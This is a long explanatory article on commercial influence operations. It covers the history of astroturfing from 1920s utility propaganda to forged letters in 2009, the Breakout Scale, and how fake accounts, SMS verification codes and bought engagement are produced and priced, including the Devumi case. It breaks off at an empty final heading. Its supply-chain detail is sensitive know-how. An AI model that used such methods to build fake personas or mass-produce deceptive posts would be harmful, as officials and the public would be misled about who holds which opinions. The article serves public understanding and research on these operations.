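# Fake Personas for Hire: How Commercial Influence Operations Became Cheap

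## What is a commercial influence operation?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. It is commercial when a company, politician or state hires a private firm to run it, much as they would hire an advertising agency.

Suppose a town council proposes to ban lorries from its streets between ten at night and six in the morning. A delivery company that depends on its night routes pays an agency to fight the ban. Over the next three weeks, two hundred fake residents post in the town's Facebook groups and email the council, saying they are worried about empty shelves and lost jobs. One is "Marion", a retired nurse with a spaniel and four months of posts about her garden.

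Marion is a *persona*, an invented identity with a name, a picture and a history, which the agency presents as a real person. The account in her name is a *sockpuppet*, because whoever runs it pretends to be someone else, independent of the agency. A *bot* is an account whose actions are carried out by software. Marion's account could be both a sockpuppet and a bot if an employee writes her posts and a program likes and shares posts for her. The agency also buys a few thousand likes for her, which are *fake engagement*, as are purchased views, followers, shares and comments. *Astroturfing* is making a paid campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. *Influence-as-a-service* is the business of selling complete covert campaigns, or a platform for running them, to any client who pays.

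The word astroturfing comes from a brand of artificial grass. In 1985 Senator Lloyd Bentsen supposedly said of a heap of letters about pending legislation that "a fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf". The story is uncertain. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, write that the letters opposed a tax on alcohol, but according to a magazine passage quoted in Merriam-Webster's entry *astroturfing*, they came from insurers. It is also unclear whether lobbyists invented the writers or got real citizens to sign prepared text. Scholars still disagree about how much the word covers. Alloing and colleagues reviewed the literature and found agreement on one point, that astroturfing is intended to make grassroots support look greater than it is.

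### Buyers, sellers and platforms

The delivery company wants the ban dropped but does not want to be seen asking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes covert campaigns that the maker of the language model Claude found among its users, gives deniability as one attraction of hiring a firm. The other is that the client does not have to build the operation itself. Hiring a firm can also protect the client legally. Fortune (2021) reported that contractors for a campaign by the American broadband industry made up public comments to a regulator. New York's attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and so found no breach of state law on their part.

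The seller wants the fee and the next contract, and need not care about the cause. LKM Company, a French advertising agency in Anthropic's account, ran a network of fake news sites whose politics shifted, apparently depending on who was paying. A seller does need something to show the client, and counts are the easiest thing to show. BBS Bilisim, an Istanbul technology company, sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with dashboards that counted the likes and views its own fake accounts produced. The total for one senior official was in the millions. Anthropic could not verify those figures, and a client would probably struggle to as well.

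Platforms have mixed motives for removing fake accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures on which a platform's revenue depends, and that users often cannot tell a convincing fake from a real person, so they do not leave in protest. But a platform would lose money if it became so full of fakes that people gave up on it. The researchers predict, but have not shown, that companies will keep the problem at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it. A council inbox or a regulator's comment page is different because the officials who run it are also the audience.

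The delivery company buys a whole campaign. The agency decides what to say and to whom, writes it, and keeps two hundred characters going for three weeks. It may well buy its materials from other sellers, in separate markets. The simplest material is raw engagement. An *engagement panel* is a website that resells likes and views in bulk from a price list, so a post's numbers go up without anyone having to read it. Accounts are sold separately. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors sell that step, known as *SMS verification*, to people who want many accounts. The vendors receive the codes on banks of SIM cards called *SIM farms*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) put the average price of one verification in the United States at 26 cents. Some large vendors sell both followers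 and accounts, with customer support.

Readers can easily confuse these products when reading about the trade. A low price for views is very weak evidence of what it costs to persuade a council.

### Where advocacy turns into deception

The company could have fought the ban openly, with a signed advertisement or a lobbyist who named the client. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, distinguishes astroturfing, in which the sponsor hides its identity, from ordinary lobbying or advertising under the sponsor's own name.

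The case is harder to judge if the company finds and organises shopkeepers who really do oppose the ban. Jakesch and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Trend Alert*, a study of campaigns that pushed topics up Twitter's trending list during an Indian general election. At least some of the people posting were genuine supporters, so the researchers distinguished the campaigns from astroturfing. They did not call them grassroots movements either, because a political organisation in the background had gathered the supporters and asked them to take part in a planned programme. They left open whether such campaigns are legitimate. I doubt there is a general answer, because much depends on whether the public can see who the organiser is.

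The company could also pay real residents to post. *Serf and Turf* (2011) uses the term *crowdturfing* for recruiting crowds of real people online to spread a hidden sponsor's message. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe a newer arrangement in which apps use a language model to send each volunteer a differently worded text to post from his or her own account. One of these apps, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Every poster is real and may believe every word, but Kunst and colleagues argue that the posts are deceptive because readers take them for independent opinions when a central office directed them.

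Marion's case involved both a false identity and a hidden sponsor, but an operation can have one without the other. Alloing and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the people speaking are who they appear to be. Friends of Glass has real supporters but a hidden sponsor. It looks like a movement of European citizens who like glass bottles, but a public relations agency runs it for the bottle makers. In 2014 Bell Canada encouraged its employees to post favourable reviews of its apps without making its own role plain, and paid a fine for it. With tweets supposedly from Amazon workers arguing against a union, anyone could see that they served Amazon's interest, but it was unclear whether the workers were who they appeared to be.

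All of this holds even when the statements are true. Suppose the ban really would raise prices, and Marion says only that. If the company printed her exact words under its own logo, a councillor would allow for the company's interest, but when the words come from Marion, the councillor makes no allowance and counts one more household against the ban. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) says that astroturfing obscures the "who" and the "why" of a message. Alloing and colleagues similarly note that a politician who publishes a lie under his own name is not astroturfing, while a group that poses as one citizen to post something genuine is.

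Fact-checking therefore misses much of the trade, and platforms have instead written rules about behaviour. In 2018 Facebook's owner, Meta, defined "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" as groups working together to mislead others "about who they are or what they're doing". According to research that Kunst and colleagues cite, Meta has since narrowed the rule towards "adversarial threat actors". A coordinated campaign by people using their own names can now fall outside it.

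### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation has spread. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations since 2014, proposed it in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and revisited it with more cases in an essay for Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). The scale considers how many communities the content has reached and how many platforms carry it. A community is a set of like-minded people who follow a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities' public statements as well as social media.

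| Category | Condition | The lorry campaign | A recorded case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Marion's posts stay in one Facebook group | Twitter bots that retweet only one another |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The posts also reach the parents' and cyclists' groups, all on Facebook | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums and usually drew no real users |
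| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Real residents pass the posts around on Facebook, X and TikTok | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in several countries picked up its content in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | The local paper quotes Marion as a worried resident | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in a 2017 article about Starbucks |
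| Five | A celebrity or leading politician amplifies it | A television chef repeats Marion's story | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiled trade papers that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, poses a credible risk of doing so, or calls for violence | The council drops the ban because of the letters | Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

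Celebrities rank above newspapers for two reasons. A candidate who repeats a claim will probably lead many outlets to report it at once, and a pop star reaches people who never look at the news. A long operation gets several ratings over time. Spamouflage spent most of its time in Category Two, but it reached Category Five once, when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

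A large audience does not by itself raise a rating. A partisan page with thousands of followers stays in Category One as long as its message circulates only among people who already agree with it. This makes the scale fairly hard to inflate with bought followers or engagement, which is useful for judging an industry that sells them. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two, regardless of the figures on its dashboards, because it saw no evidence that the content had reached authentic communities.

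The scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Nimmo deliberately wrote of "potential impact", because content has to be seen to succeed but can be seen without succeeding. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six ways of assessing impact. It distinguishes potential impact, which analysts infer from reach and engagement, from effective impact, which is a change in attitudes or actions. Establishing effective impact usually takes research on human subjects. Even a Category Six rating, where a decision is part of the record, does not show what the council would have done without the letters, since it may have been about to drop the ban anyway.

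The scale also has a problem that particularly affects commercial work, because a campaign aimed at a single office does not need to spread. Two hundred emails read only by nine councillors would rate at the bottom of the scale until the ban fell, then jump to the top. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the broader criticism that the scale suits operations that seek virality but falls short for those that never sought wide exposure, as when an operator builds relationships or settles into a community. A low rating is good evidence that content did not spread, but weak evidence that such a campaign failed.

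### Why volume carries weight

One well-argued letter from the company would cost far less than two hundred fake residents, but the company pays for the residents because a councillor cannot poll the town on every proposal and treats the inbox as a rough sample. The councillor takes each letter as a sign that someone cared enough to give up an evening to write it, and so uses the inbox to judge both how many people care and how strongly they feel.

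Schroeder and colleagues write that ordinary readers similarly adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, more than to evidence. This is reasonable as long as the peers made up their minds separately. If each of two hundred residents, judging alone, has a 60 percent chance of being right about whether the ban would hurt the town, a majority of them will be right more than 99 times in 100. If one resident wrote all two hundred letters, the letters would be right 60 times in 100, the same as a single letter. And if the company fixed the conclusion before anyone wrote a word, the letters would look the same to the councillor but contain no information about the ban.

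A large volume of comments can also be useful without persuading the official. The broadband campaign supported the Federal Communications Commission's repeal of its net neutrality rules. The commission is supposed to use public comments in shaping its rules. In internal documents, Fortune reported, the industry discussed giving the chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Presumably Pai already intended to repeal the rules, and the industry wanted to make his decision easier to defend. The campaign also included press outreach, social media campaigns and coordinated filings from companies and economists, according to the attorney general's findings as quoted by Law & Crime.

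This works only while officials believe the letters. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, an essay on the same affair, Farrell and Schneier treat the fake comments as an attack on citizens' ability to be heard by their representatives, and expect machine-written comments to drown out real voices. An official who knows that a letter costs almost nothing to fake has good reason to give every letter less weight, including both Marion's and the real nurse's. So if letters become cheaper, a buyer could end up with more of them but no more influence.

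Accounts now sell for cents and a language model can write Marion's posts, which makes a campaign cheaper to produce but doesn't show that it influences anyone. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous test of influence is a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. In the invented town, that means knowing how the council would have voted if Marion had never written. For real commercial operations, the question is whether cheaper production has led to more influence or only to more posts.

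## What did manufactured public support cost before social media?

Before social media, an agency that wanted complaints from two hundred worried residents had to find or invent each resident, then pay for paper and postage, or a telegram, for each complaint. The fullest record of such work covers the American electricity industry in the 1920s, because federal investigators spent seven years examining it.

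### The electric utilities

Private companies generated most American electricity in the 1920s, and many towns were considering plants of their own. The companies' trade association, the National Electric Light Association, had over 500 member utilities that produced more than 90 percent of the industry's output, according to a passage from Oreskes and Conway's *The Big Myth* quoted in DeSmog (2023). From 1919 the industry set up state committees to argue against public ownership. The companies paid for these committees, which had neutral names such as the Illinois Committee on Public Utility Information.

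In February 1928 the Senate passed Resolution 83, which assigned an investigation of the power industry to the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair competition. According to the commission's own history of the inquiry, several progressive senators had wanted to hold the hearings themselves and doubted that the commission was up to it. The Senate wanted to know how the industry's holding companies, which owned controlling shares in local power companies, worked. It also wanted to know whether the industry had used money, or control of "the avenues of publicity", to sway opinion on public ownership or, since 1923, to influence elections for president, vice president and the Senate.

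Hearings opened in March 1928. By the summer recess of 1929, the Federal Trade Commission (1929) had questioned 148 witnesses and received 4,489 exhibits, most of them about publicity. The Federal Trade Commission (1934) later noted that the evidence came largely from the files of the associations and state committees. As a result, the early record covers the companies' joint activities better than their individual spending.

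The work in schools was slow and needed educated people. In January 1925 Merlin Aylesworth, the association's director, wrote to the telephone company AT&T that a survey of grade-school textbooks had turned up "some very harmful material", and proposed a joint committee of the electricity, gas, tram and telephone industries. AT&T's Illinois subsidiary had already paid a young college instructor to spend several months on the textbooks in the state's schools. The committee decided to approach publishers rather than authors. The two firms that supplied most of the books had privately shown they were willing to make changes. The subsidiary's publicity manager, who sat on the committee, thought the matter "full of dynamite", because the authors would probably accuse the industry of trying to control school textbooks. He resigned from the committee that April, after AT&T's head office had urged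 him to find a way out.

Colleges were easier, since they needed money. Aylesworth advised utility managers to pay a local economics professor a retainer of one or two hundred dollars a year. The association gave Harvard's business school $30,000 a year for research on the industry. The payments didn't require professors to lie, and some no doubt already shared the industry's views, but their students had no way of knowing about the money.

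E. Hofer & Sons, a family firm in Salem, Oregon, was closer to today's commercial operators. Utilities paid it about $84,000 a year, and it sent ready-written editorials to about 14,000 small newspapers, which could print them as their own. That comes to about $6 per newspaper per year, with no extra charge for printing or distribution. But an editor still had to decide to print the piece. Buying the newspaper was a surer method. In the spring of 1929, the Commission heard evidence that utilities, or people close to them, had acquired substantial stakes in newspapers in several parts of the country. The *New York Times* ran five front-page headlines about those holdings in a single month.

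Some of the industry's advocates looked independent. Richard Washburn Child, a former ambassador to Italy, took $7,500 for a pamphlet against the federal dam planned at Boulder Canyon. Samuel Wyer, an engineer who had worked for utilities, wrote a report critical of Ontario's public power system, and the Smithsonian Institution published it. These were real people using their own names, but readers could not see who sponsored them. Hardly anything in this part of the record resembles Marion. The industry had little need to invent citizens while it could hire respected ones, though they were expensive and few.

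The total cost is hard to state. The hearings produced a figure of $25 million to $30 million a year, but it covered the industry's advertising in general, much of which appeared openly under the companies' names, so the hidden part was certainly smaller. Twelve Bell telephone companies, which were minor partners, paid the state committees $189,514 between 1926 and 1935, most of it in the first three years.

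Customers probably paid for most of it. A state regulator sets a private utility's prices to cover its operating expenses plus a return on its capital. If the company books its association dues and publicity as operating expenses and the regulator allows them, customers pay for them through their electricity bills. Aylesworth told managers not to be afraid of spending, because "the public pays the expense". Gruening (1931) took the title of *The Public Pays*, his summary of the hearings for general readers, from that remark. The Center for Biological Diversity (2022), petitioning for a new inquiry on behalf of 235 organisations, argues that customers still often pay for political spending this way. The Center is an advocate, but the mechanism is clear. A buyer who can pass the cost on to captive customers has little reason to check whether the campaign works.

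The Commission needed subpoena power to uncover all this, and even that had limits. Electric Bond & Share, one of the largest holding companies, refused to hand over its expense ledgers. Several of the Commission's lawyers worked on the court case from mid-October 1928 to nearly mid-January, and hearings on propaganda stopped in the meantime. In July 1929 a federal judge ruled that the company's witnesses had to answer questions, but that the Commission had not yet shown enough cause to demand the ledgers.

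The inquiry ended in 1935 after 96 volumes. One of the last, the Federal Trade Commission's *Utility Corporations* (1936), has 570 pages on the publicity of individual companies and groups. People often credit the inquiry with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which allowed the government to break up the holding companies. The Commission claims only that its reports were "among the influences" on the law. The propaganda findings probably influenced it less than the financial ones. The Commission's final report concentrated on finance. It found that holding companies had sold services to the local companies they controlled, in some cases at profits of 50 percent to over 300 percent of cost, and that state regulators could not reach them. Time's *Power Probe* had called the financial phase the more explosive one, because it would affect the public's finances. The exposure of the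 publicity work did more damage to the association, which disbanded in 1933 and was replaced by the Edison Electric Institute. Grist connects the loss of the association's name with the Commission's findings.

### Fifteen thousand telegrams

The industry fought the bill with a much cruder method. The clause it most feared, the "death sentence", would have dissolved most of the holding companies. In the summer of 1935, telegrams opposing the clause poured into Congress, and a Senate committee under Hugo Black of Alabama began asking who had sent them.

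*Bogus Telegrams*, a news report of July 1935, describes how a utility company's representative faked public support in Warren, a small town in Pennsylvania. According to the manager of a telegraph office there, the representative wrote the messages and sent 1,300 telegrams to the local congressman under names from the city directory, apparently without asking any of the people named. Time reported that the representative, who worked for Associated Gas & Electric, admitted to hundreds. The names were free and the texts took an afternoon or so to write, but the company had to pay the telegraph office for every message.

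Those payments also exposed the campaign. Black's committee subpoenaed the telegraph companies' records and found that private citizens had paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams, according to the U.S. Senate's history of the affair. A company can pay to send a message that a real shareholder agreed to sign, so the payments alone don't prove that the other senders were fictitious, but Warren shows that at least some were.

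The committee's method exposed the false telegrams efficiently, but it could not be used for long. *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018) describes dragnet subpoenas and the copying of millions of private telegrams, many of which belonged to opponents of President Roosevelt who had nothing to do with the utilities. The press and many in Congress objected, and in 1936 the courts ruled against the mass subpoenas.

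It is unclear whether the telegrams achieved anything. The House voted down the death sentence clause on 1 July, two weeks before the testimony about Warren, and the Act that Roosevelt signed in August contained a softened version. The industry had also sent lobbyists, and many congressmen disliked the clause for their own reasons.

### The railroads and the truckers

Black was a Supreme Court justice by the time the next large case reached Washington, and in 1961 he wrote the opinion that exempted campaigns of this kind from antitrust law.

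The case began after the Second World War, when the eastern railroads were losing long-distance freight to lorries. In 1949 their association, the Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference, hired Carl Byoir & Associates, one of the largest public relations firms in the country. Byoir used what the courts called the third-party technique. Its staff prepared articles, speeches and studies about the damage that heavy lorries did to roads, and arranged for them to appear as the views of independent people and civic groups. The railroads wanted laws that would hurt the truckers and stricter enforcement of existing laws. When Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have let truckers carry heavier loads, the truckers blamed the campaign.

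Forty-one Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They had learned a good deal about the campaign from papers that a former secretary at Byoir gave them from the firm's files. They won at trial and on appeal, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*.

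The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Black reasoned that a legislature does not breach the Act when it restrains trade by passing a valid law, such as a weight limit on lorries, and that people do not breach it by joining together to ask for such a law. Elected officials depend on hearing what people want, and he saw no sign that Congress had meant a statute about business to regulate political activity. Reading it that way would also have raised a serious question about the constitutional right to petition the government.

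The truckers argued that the railroads' purpose was to destroy a competitor. Black replied that people often seek laws in the hope of benefiting themselves or hurting a rival, and that disqualifying them for this would deprive the government of a source of information and take away the right to speak from the people with the most at stake. The truckers also pointed to the deception, which had weighed heavily with the trial court. Black called it "reprehensible" and observed that both industries had practised it, but he held that it made no difference under the Sherman Act, which prohibits restraints on trade and contains no code of ethics for politics. The truckers had lost some customers because of the bad publicity, but Black considered this an incidental effect of a real attempt to influence the law. He left one exception, for a campaign that is a "mere sham" to cover direct interference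 with a competitor's business.

The argument about motive is convincing. The argument about deception is harder to reconcile with the rest, because if officials need to hear what people want, letters and studies with a false origin leave them worse informed. Black avoided this problem by deciding only what one statute covered. He did not hold that the Constitution protects a false name on a letter, and other laws, such as those against fraud or forgery, could still apply. In 1972 the Court added that misrepresentations the law tolerates in politics do not have the same immunity in court proceedings. The Federal Trade Commission's current rules on fake reviews rest on a separate area of law, consumer protection.

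*Noerr* removed what could have been the trade's largest expense, antitrust damages. A company that wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its damages, and the obvious plaintiff in a case over hired opinion is the rival industry, which has the money and a reason to sue. After 1961 the rival generally had to respond with a campaign of its own, which brought agencies more work.

### Grassroots by contract

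Byoir mostly placed material in front of the public. From the 1970s, a newer kind of firm charged clients to have constituents write to, call and visit officials. Senator Bentsen's supposed 1985 remark about AstroTurf was aimed at these firms. The sociologist Edward Walker traced their growth in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) and found about two-fifths of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, on their client lists.

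Walker also found that most of the work was not faked. Consultants usually looked for people who were likely to agree with the client and had written to officials before, because they needed the least persuading. The consultant then gave them facts, a draft and a telephone line to the right office. This is closer to the organised shopkeepers in the lorry campaign than to Marion. Walker objects partly on grounds of equality, because such campaigns amplify the people who already take part in politics most. He also thought that campaigns often backfired when they hid their sponsor or pressured their recruits, which gave consultants some commercial reason to be honest.

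William Greider described one of the best-known firms, Bonner and Associates, in *Who Will Tell the People* (1992). Its Washington office had 300 phone lines and a computer system to match callers with congressional districts. In 1990 the car industry hired the firm to oppose stricter fuel-economy standards. Bonner's staff looked in six states for respected local organisations that might worry about smaller cars, including groups for elderly and disabled people. They briefed these groups on the industry's case and brought some of their representatives to Washington for a press conference. The groups were real, and some of their worries probably were too, since a wheelchair needs a large boot, but they had not been thinking about fuel economy until the firm phoned them. Jack Bonner put his fee for the campaign somewhere between $500,000 and $1 million.

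That work required the consent of the organisations Bonner phoned. In 2009 the firm went ahead without it. The House of Representatives was about to vote on a climate bill, and the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, funded by coal and power companies, wanted undecided Democrats to hear from local groups worried about electricity prices. It hired the Hawthorn Group, a public affairs firm, which hired Bonner. At least a dozen of the letters that reached three members of Congress were forgeries, written on the letterheads of groups that had not agreed to them. One used the name of a Hispanic organisation in Charlottesville, Virginia, and others used the name of the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

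Bonner blamed a temporary employee and dismissed him. The firm had discovered the forgeries through its own checks some days before the vote and told Hawthorn, but nobody told the members of Congress until afterwards. The public learned of them about five weeks after the vote, when a Charlottesville newspaper reported that the Hispanic group had disowned its letter. A House committee then held a hearing. The bill had passed the House by 219 votes to 212. Of the three recipients, Tom Perriello of Virginia voted for it and two members from Pennsylvania voted against. The letters therefore failed to sway Perriello, and whether they influenced the other two is unknown.

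Employees who have to produce letters of support have an incentive to forge them, because getting a local charity to sign one can take hours on the phone, while typing a false one takes a few minutes. In 2017, contractors did the same thing on a much larger scale when they fabricated public comments on net neutrality.

### What each contact cost

| Campaign | Cost | Labour | What limited the scale | How it came to light |
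|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities, 1919–1928 | About $6 a year per newspaper for Hofer's editorials; $7,500 for one pamphlet by a former ambassador | Committee staff in many states, professors, writers | Editors, publishers and professors had to cooperate | Subpoenas and seven years of federal hearings |
| Telegrams against the 1935 bill | A telegraph charge for each message | One agent with a city directory in Warren | The charge rose with every message | Telegraph companies' records and staff |
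| Railroads and Byoir, from 1949 | An agency's fee and expenses, which the railroads shared | Professional writers and organisers | Each outside group had to lend its name | A former secretary's papers and the truckers' lawsuit |
| Bonner for the car industry, 1990 | $500,000 to $1 million | Telephone staff searching six states | Each group needed finding, briefing and transporting | No leak: Bonner discussed it with a journalist |
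| Bonner for the coal coalition, 2009 | Fees through two layers of contractors | Temporary callers and letter-writers | Any named group could disown its letter | The firm's own checks, then a local newspaper |

A campaign of this kind has a fixed cost for the agency's planning, phone room and lists, plus a cost for each contact. Suppose that in 2009 a caller earned $15 an hour and needed two hours on average to find a willing citizen and get a letter signed. Each letter then cost $30 in wages and 44 cents in postage. Fifty thousand letters would have cost about $1.5 million in wages and postage, including $22,000 for stamps. The wage and the two hours are assumptions, but labour would remain the main expense under any plausible ones. Each additional letter costs the same, so a campaign ten times as large needs roughly ten times the callers.

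Forgery lowers *c* but doesn't eliminate it. At fifteen minutes each, fifty thousand false letters take 12,500 hours to write, or about a year of full-time work for six people. Form letters are faster, but officials recognise them. The risk of discovery also grows with volume. If each letter has a one in a hundred chance of leading an office to phone the supposed author, a batch of twelve has an 11 percent chance of discovery and a batch of two hundred has an 87 percent chance. People who know about the scheme add to the risk, and a large campaign needed many of them, such as the secretary at Byoir and the utilities' telegraph clerk.

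The cost explains who bought these campaigns. Electricity, railroads, cars and coal are all large industries, and in most cases the companies acted through an association, which let them share the fixed cost. They also had enough at stake for a million dollars to seem reasonable. The utilities also had customers who could not easily refuse to pay.

The known cases exaggerate how often the buyers were large. Most of this evidence came from subpoenas, lawsuits and congressional hearings, which rarely target a small firm in a local dispute. The delivery company could have forged two hundred letters to its council in 1985, since at fifteen minutes each they would have taken one typist little more than a week. Walker's client lists are better evidence that the buyers were mostly large, because they do not depend on anyone having been caught, although firms presumably advertise their famous clients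 first. A small company could not afford a campaign across many districts, with letters that differed from one another and writers who could still be reached when someone called back.

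## How did fake accounts and engagement get a price list?

Before social media, most of the cost of a false letter was the time an employee spent on it. Online sellers cut that cost by dividing the work into stages, doing each in bulk and posting their prices on open websites. The delivery company's agency can visit one of these sites, paste in the link to Marion's post about night deliveries and order a thousand likes without needing to know how the seller produces them.

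### From a like back to a SIM card

An engagement panel is a site that sells likes and other engagement, but its owner may not produce any of it. Bay and Fredheim (2019) found in *Falling Behind* that the first sellers appeared in Russia, and that later sellers elsewhere in Europe often just resold the Russian services. Their study began a series of test purchases by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga that is not part of NATO's command. In the next round, Bay, Dek and colleagues (2020) described a longer chain in *Social Media Manipulation 2020*. A European seller probably depended on Russian software, and the Russian firms hired contractors in Asia for much of the manual work. The three sellers in that round claimed to have completed more than 17 million orders in total, and one claimed 190,000 regular customers with a staff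 of 27, though sellers have reason to exaggerate such numbers. The sellers advertised openly on search engines and on the platforms themselves.

A thousand likes on one post normally take a thousand accounts, because each account can like it only once. Someone in the supply chain therefore keeps a stock of accounts and reuses them for later orders. Bay and Fredheim put the price of a simple account, with no picture or posts, at a few cents, and platforms usually block such accounts quickly. An "aged" account with a long history could cost several hundred euros and often stayed online for years.

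The difference in price largely pays for time and human attention. Platforms are most suspicious of new accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) explains that bot farms therefore spend a while "farming" accounts, having them add friends, join groups and comment so that they look like ordinary users, before using them. The likes on Marion's post would come from cheap accounts, while her own account, with four months of posts about her garden, is an expensive one.

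Most of these accounts began with an SMS verification code. *Can You Rely on OTPs?*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, describes vendors who sell only the code, so the customer doesn't need a SIM card or a phone. At least one vendor didn't need its own SIM cards either, because it used malware on thousands of Android phones to intercept the codes without the owners' knowledge. The vendors in the University of Cambridge's research instead run SIM farms with thousands of cards.

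Buyers use codes for much more than political or commercial persuasion. In 2018, according to Trend Micro, a criminal group bought enough codes to register over 400,000 accounts on a Starbucks app in China. Each new account came with a coupon for a free drink, and the group sold the coupons online.

### One card, hundreds of sales

A platform can refuse a phone number already used to open an account there, but it normally cannot tell whether the number has been used elsewhere, so a number already used for Facebook still works for Tinder, Uber and Nike. Anton Dek, who co-leads the University of Cambridge project, says that vendors recover the cost of a SIM card by selling codes for apps in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and then profit from "the long tail of other platforms".

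Suppose a SIM card costs $2 and the vendor sells verification codes for twenty popular platforms at 10 cents each. Those sales pay for the card. If the vendor then sells codes for eighty less popular platforms at 5 cents each, it earns another $4, nearly all of it profit, because receiving one more text costs almost nothing. Someone who bought the card only to open a Facebook account would have spent the whole $2 on that one account. The 10 cents is close to the real price of codes for several large platforms, but the other prices are invented. The example shows why a maker of fake accounts would rather buy codes than own SIM cards, and why codes for obscure platforms can be so cheap.

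The other stages probably separated for similar reasons. A farm that has spent weeks on an account can sell it to a panel, a scammer or an agency, whichever pays most. A panel spreads the cost of its software over millions of small orders. A reseller needs only a website that customers can find and understand, not accounts or software. Because of this specialisation, most sellers know little about the purpose of an order. For example, the vendor that receives Marion's code has no reason to ask whether the buyer wants to fight a lorry ban or collect free coffee.

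Buyers usually pay in cryptocurrency. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the latest of the Riga centre's tests, attributes this to speed, easy payment across borders and weak enforcement. Many sellers use a payment firm that pools many customers' money before passing it on, which makes it hard to see who was paid.

### Devumi's price list

The American company Devumi first brought the trade to wide public attention. In January 2018, a *New York Times* investigation estimated that the company had at least 3.5 million automated accounts. In a passage quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Twitter and the Bots*, the newspaper wrote that Devumi had sold each account "many times over" and supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers. That is an average of about 57 sales per account.

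Devumi charged less per follower for larger orders. LeMarchand, writing for the news site Digit, found 500 Twitter followers for sale at $10, or 2 cents each. The *Times* paid $225 for 25,000, or 0.9 cents each, according to Firstpost's *Digital marketing company Devumi to be probed for selling fake followers*. The largest package was half a million followers for $3,997, or 0.8 cents each, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's *New York and Florida AGs Settle Charges with Seller of Fake Social* (2019). An account that follows 57 customers at 0.9 cents each brings in about 50 cents, so reusing accounts let Devumi sell a follower for less than the account itself was worth.

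The Star's *New York settles with sellers of fake online followers, likes* (2019) reports that Devumi and its sister companies took in about $15 million from roughly 250,000 sales between 2015 and 2017. The average sale was therefore about $60, whereas the car industry paid Bonner at least $500,000 for one campaign in 1990. At Devumi's listed prices, 200 million followers would have brought in at most about $4 million, so most of the revenue presumably came from views, likes and other products, or from customers who paid more than the listed prices. Five million YouTube views, for example, cost about $22,000.

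The buyers wanted to look popular to someone who might hire, book or invest in them. The Federal Trade Commission, which brought its own case in 2019, listed actors, athletes, musicians, writers, partners in law firms, investment professionals and motivational speakers among them. It counted more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers and over 32,000 for YouTube views. ETCentric's summary of the *Times* investigation, *Company Offers Twitter Followers, Bots That Retweet for a Fee*, also mentions politicians and overseas governments, but gives no sign that they were a large part of the business. The New York settlement found that some customers thought the endorsements came from real people, according to The Hill's *Company that sold fake social media followers settles with NY state*.

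Many of the accounts copied real people's profiles. The Colorado Attorney General's *Weiser announces judgment against seller of fake social media activity* (2019) describes how Devumi used a real user's picture and personal details to make a near-duplicate account. Devumi didn't have to invent people this way, but the people it copied then appeared to follow and recommend strangers.

New York and Florida settled with Devumi at the start of 2019, and the company agreed to pay each state $50,000 to cover the state's costs. It was the first time a law enforcement agency had found the sale of fake engagement deceptive. According to Davis+Gilbert, the attorneys general thought these sales deceived advertisers who chose whom to sponsor by follower counts, ordinary users, and voters and journalists who took a large following as a sign of credibility. Colorado obtained another $50,000 in September.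 In October the FTC obtained a $2.5 million judgment against the owner, German Calas, equal to the amount it said the companies had paid him. It suspended most of the judgment once he paid $250,000, but the full amount becomes due if he lied about his finances. The order also bans Calas and Devumi from selling social media influence.

The payments add up to about $400,000, which is less than 3 percent of three years' revenue and 16 percent of what Calas allegedly took home. After the *Times* article, Twitter blocked the company's accounts and removed them from customers' follower counts, and Devumi shut down in mid-2018, months before the first settlement. Publicity and the loss of its accounts seem to have hurt Devumi more than the law did. The FTC's legal argument may still matter to other sellers. The agency argued that supplying customers with the means to deceive people was itself deceptive,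 so it did not have to show that Devumi had misled its own customers. According to The Hill, New York's attorney general did not address whether buying followers was legal.

### What a verification code costs

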